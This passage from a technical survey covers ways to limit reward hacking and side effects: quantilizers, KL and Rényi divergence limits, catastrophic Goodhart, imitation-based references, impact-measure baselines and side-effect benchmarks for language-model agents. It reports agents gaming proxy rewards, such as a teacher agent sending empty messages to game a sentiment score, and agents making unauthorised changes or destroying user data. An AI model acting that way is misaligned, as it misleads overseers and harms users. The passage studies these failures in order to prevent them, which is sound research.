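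Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. He collected human demonstrations and trained networks to imitate the fraction that scored highest on a proxy reward. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
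|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: move a hopping robot forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks, but beat plain imitation on only one. This is weaker support than the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" suggests. The results also don't match the theory, which gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball. One likely reason is that the guarantee applies to exact sampling from the best fraction of D, while these networks only approximated it from limited examples. Video Pinball had 380 recorded games, so the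 best 1% was about four games.

A more serious problem arises when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.01, three decisions in a row can become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. For example, suppose a computer virus consists of 100 tokens of text, and the trusted distribution gives each token a probability of 1/2 after the ones before it. Each token is ordinary, but a quantilizer applied to one token at a time with q = 0.5 could choose all of them with certainty, which would make the whole program 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely.

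Quantilizing whole plans restores the limit, since the plan is then the action. But the agent has to find a plan in the best 1%, which takes about 100 sampled plans, and it gets much less optimisation than it would from choosing well at each step. Quantilizing each decision separately also increases total expected harm at most 1/q-fold if the decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each one. The virus violates the second condition, because no single token does any harm.

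### Limits on an average

A KL limit applies to the average log ratio under the new policy, so a few ratios can be enormous if the policy rarely uses them or if the budget is large enough. A useful way to see this is through Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α called the order:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)

Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. If an agent maximises its score minus a multiple of its divergence from the base policy, then at order 1 its policy is the base policy reweighted exponentially by score. At order infinity, as *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* points out, the agent is a quantilizer.

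A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a ratio of exactly 100 for every action it can take, so its divergence from D is log 100, or 4.6 nats, at every order. The table shows the highest probability of disaster that a limit of 4.6 nats on each divergence permits.

| Disaster rate under the trusted distribution | Limit on the largest ratio | Limit on order-2 divergence | Limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in ten million | 0.03% | 25% |
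| One in a million | One in ten thousand | 1% | 38% |
| One in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 75% |

A policy would reach these probabilities only if the disaster had a high proxy reward, so the table describes worst cases. But a KL limit of a few nats alone provides only a very weak guarantee against rare disasters. Making a disaster a thousand times rarer under the trusted distribution lowers the worst case only from 75% to 38%.

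### Heavy-tailed rewards

Limiting an average is an especially weak guarantee when very high rewards are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxy rewards with a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target.

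The proof picks a very high threshold and slightly raises the probability of exceeding it. Suppose the base policy exceeds a reward of t with probability t⁻². It then exceeds 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁸. A new policy that does so with probability 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, adds at least about 10 to the mean reward. Its KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

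Higher thresholds make this cheaper still.

| Threshold | Base probability | New probability | Added to mean reward, at least | KL | Order-2 divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.00015 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.003 nats | 18.4 nats |

If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the first change would require about 10 nats instead of 0.01. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section assumes that the reward is not heavy-tailed. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the normalising constant Z is infinite for every β and there is no optimum.

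In a language model, the reward depends only on the finished text, and Kwa and colleagues show that a suitable choice of token probabilities can produce any such change in the distribution of texts. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some policies achieve unlimited proxy reward while their KL divergence from the base policy shrinks to zero and their true utility ends up no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that optimisation can fail to achieve anything useful, which is weaker than the name implies. Showing that it does damage requires a further argument about what the high-error outputs are.

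Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without limit. Independence means that a reply's true quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence, and the assumption is hard to relax. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but large errors occur only for mediocre replies. Selecting for high reward then mostly selects mediocre replies with inflated scores, and true utility levels off.

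To see which case applies in practice, the paper tests two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only sequences with modest rewards, which Llama would almost never write.

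These tests are encouraging but inconclusive. A sample of 30,000 gives almost no information about events with probability 10⁻⁸, which is where the table above begins. Rewards also can't be strictly heavy-tailed when there are only finitely many texts, so the practical question is whether extreme scores are common enough to behave like a heavy tail. A light-tailed reward isn't sufficient either. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true reward. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains this, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

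The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. This works when the reward is only a stand-in, but it can add a new error. Financial returns, for example, really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a huge gain to one that just reaches the cap. If the reward also has a lower limit, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to replace KL with a higher-order divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite when the probability that the reward exceeds t falls like exp(−t^θ). For θ below 1 this is a heavy tail, though a lighter one than t⁻². In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring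 tokens, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and brought the proxy closer to a "gold" reward than KL did. One would expect this because some changes that barely affect KL have a clear effect on the order-2 divergence, as the last column of the table shows. But the result limits how far the proxy can rise and doesn't show that true utility improves.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used KL divergence for regularisation as of 2026, and many other regularisation methods have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

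### Comparing visited states instead of actions

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as a trusted one and still reach very different states. A driver who turns the wheel half a degree further than a careful driver, every second, soon leaves the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less.

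Their framework, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, set out and extend, starts from a precise assumption about the proxy. Over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r greater than zero. Elsewhere they can differ without limit. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. To prevent it, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √χ², where

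χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

and μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so this method changes two things at once. It compares visited states instead of actions, and it penalises large ratios more heavily than KL does. The second change matters because, as Kwa and colleagues note, KL has the same weakness with heavy tails when one applies it to visited states.

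Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a guarantee of this kind. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. The gain in true reward is then at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.2 if χ² is 2, but allows a loss of up to 0.4 if χ² is 5. The bound applies only if the policy stays within the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Outside them, the correlation assumption does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

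They train the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, instead of adding a penalty to the proxy reward. In five simulated environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is partly to be expected, since their method optimises worst-case return. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method is useful.

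Both methods need a value for r, which depends on the reference policy. A proxy can correlate well with true reward for a cautious driver and poorly for a reckless one. Changing the reference policy therefore changes the assumption behind the guarantee as well as the penalty. To calculate r, the designers must observe the true reward on at least a sample of what the reference policy does.

### When the reference only imitates the trusted policy

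These guarantees are relative to the distribution in the formula. In practice, nobody can write down the distribution of actions a trustworthy person would take, so developers train a model to imitate it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, but points out that the model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good.

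The imitation can be close to the original by the usual standard and still provide no safety. Here τ is the trusted policy, β is the imitation (not the strength of a penalty), and π is the final policy. Training an imitator makes KL(τ ‖ β) small, so β gives reasonable probability to whatever τ does. The KL constraint then makes KL(π ‖ β) small. But safety depends on KL(π ‖ τ), which Cohen and colleagues show can be infinite even when the other two are arbitrarily small.

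Their example requires only one dangerous action. Suppose the trusted policy τ never takes it, the imitation β takes it 1% of the time, and the final policy π is identical to β. Then KL(τ ‖ β) is about 0.01 nats and KL(π ‖ β) is zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. Quantilizers have the same problem. Suppose people cause a disaster one time in a million and their imitation causes it one time in a thousand. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the imitation could cause the disaster up to one time in ten. The limit would be one in ten thousand if the quantilizer were based on the people themselves.

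Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves, favors hypotheses with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' rule. The argument has four steps, beginning with the loophole from the first section.

1. In a new kind of situation, the imitator leaves some probability on actions that the person would never take.
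2. A reward-seeking agent can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that achieve nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever maximises this reward".
4. An open-minded imitator is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

The proof gives a lower bound on the weight of a reward-seeking hypothesis. For any hypothesis about the person and any event that has never happened, we can construct a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event happens and predicts reward-seeking behaviour from then on. Both fit all the evidence so far equally well, so their relative weights have not changed since the start. The program for the second hypothesis is Δ bits longer, to hold descriptions of the reward and the event, a number that the search uses as its target, and a small fixed amount of code.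 Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

Since the same construction works for every hypothesis, the imitator assigns reward-seeking behaviour a total probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) once the event has happened. Switching to that behaviour therefore adds at most about Δ bits to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent goes on acting. If Δ were 100 bits, the total added would be at most about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

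More training data helps little, because it makes simple unprecedented events harder to find only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

Cohen and colleagues don't attribute this problem to KL. They show that total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would do worse even with a perfect imitation. A limit of 0.01 on that distance permits a 1% chance of an action that the trusted policy never takes, whereas any finite KL limit rules out such an action.

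### A silent teacher

Theorem 1 describes an imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead of a KL penalty, and the network's design prevented it from exceeding that budget.

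The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to elicit an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish this pattern. Further empty messages then used almost none of the budget, because Mixtral had come to assign them high probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more rewards into the same number of tokens. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used most of it on the same pattern but couldn't fully establish it.

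GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time. So the agents with more room to optimise did worse, as one would expect if the reward was a poor guide.

The behaviour is better evidence than the judge's preferences. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is confiding in them. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitation but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. Their claim is a judgement about the training data, since nobody counted such conversations.

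The effect was no weaker in longer conversations. With the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but empty messages were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Average divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy has moved, and developers should report the total over a conversation or task.

The experiment supports steps 1, 2 and 4 of the argument but does not test step 3. Silence is simple and earned a high reward in this setting, but the reward is not what makes it simple. The study also has only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Mixtral and the judge are now old models, and a stronger imitator might give silence a lower probability. The theorem suggests that better imitation would not remove the problem, but the experiment can't show whether that holds for real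 models.

### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda propose a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses. The cautious one keeps only the plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

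A hypothesis counts as plausible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it by weight.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary average | | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Lowest, all three kept | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

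The ordinary imitator gives action C a 4% probability, which a reward-seeking agent could increase. With α at 0.05, the cautious imitator keeps all three hypotheses, rules out C, and asks for help 40% of the time. With α at 0.2, it discards the third hypothesis and asks for help only 10% of the time.

As long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. α has to be smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's initial weight to keep that hypothesis for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody knows that weight in advance, so the designers have to estimate it, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below it. A smaller α is safer but means asking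 the person more questions.

It is unclear how many more questions the agent will ask. The theory guarantees that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking is finite. The probability of asking must therefore tend to zero, but it can do so slowly. For example, the guarantee allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, in which case the agent asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stops asking. An agent that can't get help has to be able to stop, and if stopping earns no reward, the agent has an incentive to act whenever its constraint allows.

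The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe could occur, because the models might all omit the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour would limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

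Even an exact version would keep KL's weakness for actions that the person takes very rarely. According to the earlier table, a 4.6-nat budget could still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38%. But the proof would work equally well with a limit on every probability ratio instead. If a policy gives each action at most 1/q times the cautious imitator's probability, and the imitator's probability never exceeds the person's, then the policy gives each action at most 1/q times the person's probability. That would extend the quantilizer's guarantee to a reference learned from data, but it would require asking for help whenever the allowed probabilities add up to less than 1.

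## Choosing the baseline for an impact measure

The guarantees in the previous section limit how unusual an agent's behaviour can be. An impact measure instead limits how much the agent changes the world, whatever actions it uses. At each step it subtracts λ · d(s, b) from the reward, where d measures how far the actual state s deviates from the baseline b. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues treat b and d as separate choices because each can cause a different kind of bad behaviour.

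The penalty should outweigh small gains but not large ones. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so even a moderate penalty is enough to make it avoid the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should be large enough to exceed the penalty.

### Relative reachability

A simple choice of d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so d is no larger after breaking a hundred vases than after breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state.

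Let R(s; x) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the fastest route from s to x and γ is a number no greater than 1. If there is no route, R(s; x) is zero. (If outcomes are random, R is the highest expected value of γⁿ that any policy achieves.) Then

d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states x. A state adds to the penalty only if it is easier to reach from the baseline than from where the agent actually is. The factor 1/N gives every state equal weight, just as a related measure, attainable utility preservation, gives equal weight to every goal.

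The main example below is a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose there are only three states, the vase breaks after one more step on the belt, and the agent needs one step to take it off or put it back. With γ = 0.99, the reachabilities are as follows.

| From | To "on the belt" | To "safe" | To "broken" |
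|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Safe | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The starting state as baseline

The easiest baseline to compute is the agent's starting state, b = s₀, which here is the vase on the belt. If the vase breaks, the first two states become unreachable and the penalty is (1 + 0.99)/3, or 0.66, at every step. If the agent takes the vase off the belt and leaves it off, the penalty is only 0.007, so the agent does this, as its designers want.

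This works only because the task is to prevent a natural change. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. The researchers call this interference, and it can occur whenever other people or natural processes change the world irreversibly.

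### Inaction from the start

Interference disappears if b is the state the world would have reached by now had the agent done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop the customer.

With the vase, however, the baseline is a broken vase. While the vase is safe, the broken state is slightly harder to reach than it would have been, by 1 − 0.98, and the penalty is 0.007 at every step. If the agent has already collected its reward, it can end this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. The penalty is tiny, but nothing else in the reward favours leaving the vase alone. Undoing one's own achievement like this is called offsetting.

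Whether offsetting occurs also depends on d. If γ is 1, "broken" is fully reachable from "safe", so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset. If d also counts the states that have become easier to reach, the penalty for saving the vase is 0.67 per step, and the incentive to break it is much stronger.

### Inaction for one step

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized 0.007 once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, leaving the vase alone is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero and the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

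This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a safe vase on the belt. At that moment the vase is still intact, and the penalty is only 0.003. One step later the vase breaks, but it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing during that step, so there is no further penalty.

The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The measure then averages reachability over each of these two futures, giving later steps less weight. The vase soon breaks in the future that starts from the actual state and stays safe in the other, so the penalty for putting it on the belt is again about 0.66. An earlier version by Alexander Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, so it missed anything that happened after that moment.

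Simulating inaction after an action can also overstate harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation, the agent takes off but does nothing to prepare its landing, so the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction, which would require predicting that policy.

### Results in gridworlds

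Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in small grid worlds, averaging over 20 runs. Besides the vase and sushi worlds, they used one with a box that the agent must push aside without getting it stuck in a corner, and another with an off switch that the agent can disable. The table shows the results for relative reachability.

| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction from the start | One-step inaction, rolled forward |
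|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Keep the vase off the belt | Passed | Passed only if γ = 1 and only losses of reachability count | Passed |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Leave the off switch alone | Passed | Passed only if gains count too | Not tested |

No version of relative reachability can pass all four tests when the baseline is inaction from the start (the second column). Saving the vase requires a measure that counts only losses, but leaving the off switch alone requires one that also counts gains.

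An impact penalty with a badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An agent penalised using relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and γ at 0.99, scored 0.

The bad results are stronger evidence than the good ones because they occurred despite two advantages. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which a real designer could not measure so easily. The agents also had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing.

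### A baseline for chaotic worlds

A single baseline state is of little use if tiny disturbances soon change everything. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a set of larger test worlds with this property. Each is a grid of cells that follow the rules of John Conway's Game of Life, living or dying according to how many living neighbours they have. Some worlds also contain "spawners", which create new living cells at random. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and should leave the others alone.

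The SafeLife benchmark uses a distribution of states as its baseline. If the agent finishes at step t, the benchmark runs a copy of the world without the agent for t steps, then records the next 1,000 states. It also records 1,000 states after the agent finishes. For each type of cell, it calculates how often that type occupies each square in each set of states, then finds the least movement needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as 0.2, moving it by five squares as 0.76, and creating a new one as 1.

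This method assumes that one run, observed long enough, shows the same mix of states as many separate runs observed at a single moment. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that this holds well enough here because patterns on a small grid usually settle down or keep changing on short time scales.

The method requires a lot of computation. After an episode of 1,000 steps, it has to simulate 2,000 steps without the agent and another 1,000 after the agent has finished. Applying it throughout training would require about 1,000 extra steps for each training step. The result is also noisy. Two runs without any agent should show no deviation, but with random spawners they differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Halving this error would take 4,000 recorded states instead of 1,000.

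For these reasons, and because agents shouldn't train on the test itself, the researchers used the distribution only for testing. During training they tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The penalty reduced side effects somewhat in otherwise static worlds. It worked badly in worlds with spawners, where, as in the sushi problem but on a larger scale, agents had an incentive to destroy the spawners rather than let new patterns grow.

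Lindner and colleagues explain that chaos is a problem for training too, because if every ordinary movement changes the weather a few weeks later, every movement receives a large penalty. The agent then does nothing if λ is high, and the penalty fails to prevent real harm if λ is low. They propose comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over all outside disturbances, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did this.

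Their proposal turns the baseline into a full distribution and d into a divergence, so the questions about direction and support from the first section apply again. It also changes what counts as an impact. If an agent's movements happened to send a storm to one town instead of another, without making a storm more likely in either, the agent would receive no penalty. This seems right for an effect nobody could have predicted.

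### When inaction is a bad standard

The one-step baseline does worst in the driving example from the first section, because doing nothing would cause a crash at every bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent could therefore even spill coffee in the car without a penalty. A baseline of inaction from the start is safer if the car begins in a garage, but Lindner and colleagues note that it is no better if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

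The opposite problem occurs when the agent should change what would otherwise happen, because an inaction baseline treats a rescue, like an act of vandalism, as a departure from that outcome. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a side-effect penalty with the one-step baseline in a gridworld where a person is trapped in a large vat. In the simplest version with a trapped person, an agent without the penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time by smashing the vat, which was in its way. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. The researchers had to add a separate reward for helping others, which raised the rate to 99.8%.

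Offsetting can also be desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the one-step baseline and inaction rolled forward, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no incentive to do so. A baseline of inaction from the start would provide that incentive, but it would also encourage the agent to put the other vase back on the belt.

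They distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. Opening the door is a means of completing the task, so the agent should close it again. The intact vase is a consequence of completing the task, and often the reason for it, so the agent should leave the vase intact. No inaction baseline contains this information.

Researchers have suggested several ways around these problems, each of which needs something extra.

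- An expert can design a safe policy to replace inaction, such as following the road. This requires someone to know what is safe in every situation the agent might meet. Lindner and colleagues consider it slow and sometimes impossible, and regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.
- Designers can use inaction from the start and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. The task then needs a recognisable end. The reward must also be large enough to prevent offsetting but small enough not to excuse other harm, and it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.
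- A causal graph can show which states follow from reaching the goal. The agent may undo anything except those states. This needs a correct graph and, again, a task with a definite goal.
- The agent can plan over a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing from the start of that period. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest this as a compromise, because it encourages the agent to close the door but not to reverse changes made long ago, on which other people may have come to rely. Someone has to choose the length of the period, and effects that appear after it has ended go unnoticed.

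The last option seems the most practical, but it can fail in the example of the vase on the belt. If the period covers both taking the vase off the belt and the moment when it would have broken, the agent still has an incentive to put it back.

### What counts as doing nothing

All inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions. Lindner and colleagues mention only briefly that the usual definition assumes a "non-action" exists. But the designers decide what that action is when they list the possible actions. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly treats it as something the modeller adds to the list, and notes that taking it can still turn out badly for the agent.

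The one-step baseline can depend on how actions are defined, even when the physical possibilities are the same. Suppose a car is on a long bend. If each action sets the angle of the wheels, zero means straight ahead, so doing nothing sends the car off the road. If each action instead changes the angle, zero means keeping the current turn, so the car stays on the road.

Real systems have the same ambiguity. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes a robot arm that should stay still when it has received no instruction, and defines staying still as zero movement with the gripper open. This definition is reasonable at the beginning of a task, when the arm is presumably empty. But as a one-step baseline for an arm carrying a vase, it would mean dropping the vase.

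For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the baseline. The silent teacher in the previous section sent empty messages to a student who needed a reply. With the empty string as the one-step baseline, the measure would have assigned that behaviour zero impact.

An alternative is to define inaction as never having deployed the agent. This differs from deploying an agent that does nothing, because an idle robot can still block a doorway. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent this baseline without a null action. They give the world a separate set of transition probabilities for the case in which nobody deploys the agent. The baseline value is the designer's expected reward in that case, and performance below it is harmful.

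They add a second reference value because a robot that knocks over a vase also performs below the baseline, and that is not a catastrophe. The second value is what the designer would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. The further performance falls from the baseline towards this second value, the more catastrophic the outcome. This approach avoids arguments over null actions, but it requires a forecast of what people would do without the agent. It also uses the designer's true preferences, so it is a tool for analysis and can't replace a penalty meant to make up for a badly specified reward.

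### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and change access permissions. Several benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 measure the side effects, mostly against a statement of what the agent was allowed to do or should have left intact, rather than against inaction. One reason is that users ask these agents to change things, and a comparison with inaction would count the requested change as well as the damage.

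*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorised in each of 201 office tasks and counts every other change as collateral damage. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on a related support ticket without being asked. Overall, the models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%.

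If a request is ambiguous, the authorised list is empty, because the agent should ask before it acts. Any change then counts as damage, as it would under an inaction baseline. The damage rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the rest.

The benchmark's creators also recalculated the overall rate with more permissive rules. The last column shows how closely the models' ranking matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

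| Rule | Runs with collateral damage | Match with original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed changes are allowed | 15.2% | n/a |
| Some routine bookkeeping is allowed too | 15.2% | 1.00 |
| Any change to an authorised item is allowed | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| Only changes visible to outsiders count | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The choice of reference can therefore halve the headline figure, but it changes the ranking of models less. People also disagree about which changes the user authorised. Three annotators judged 106 changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them.

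*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tests for one specific harm in each task. For example, a user wants one file appended to another by a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent completes the task by emptying the second file, which destroys the user's data. Leading agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the designated harm.

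Chen and colleagues adjusted each task until a weaker model caused the harm, and kept only tasks where this succeeded, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary use. Each test also checks for a single outcome, so the figure can miss other damage. Comparing the files against an inaction baseline would reveal any other change, but not whether the user wanted it.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which studies agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, still uses a version of the starting-state baseline. The reference is the correct state before the agent's "correction". In one case, a workflow already uses the right version of a piece of software, but the agent is told to go back to an obsolete one because of a false claim about a contract. The starting state is a good baseline here because the researchers made sure it was correct.

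Delayed effects are still hard to measure. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) judges harm against what the user authorised, but limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns. It acknowledges that these runs may miss failures that emerge over several days.

The one-step baseline is still used to control agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weaker overseers score both each action an agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as deferring or doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. After each step, λ rises if the action caused a violation and falls slightly if it did not. With a target violation rate of 5%, a violation raises λ 19 times as much as a safe step lowers it, so the changes balance when one step in 20 is a violation.

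In tests on code editing and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets. The guarantee depends on how often the cautious alternative causes violations, because a high enough λ makes the agent choose it every time. If deferring or doing nothing causes violations in 10% of steps, raising λ cannot guarantee a rate of 5%.

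## Choosing the distribution over goals in measures of power and impact

Several impact measures compare how well an agent could pursue various goals from the actual state and from the baseline, so their results depend on which goals they include and how they weight them. Measures of an agent's power also need a distribution over goals. The goals represent what people might want in an impact measure, but what the agent might want in a prediction about power.

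### Attainable utility preservation

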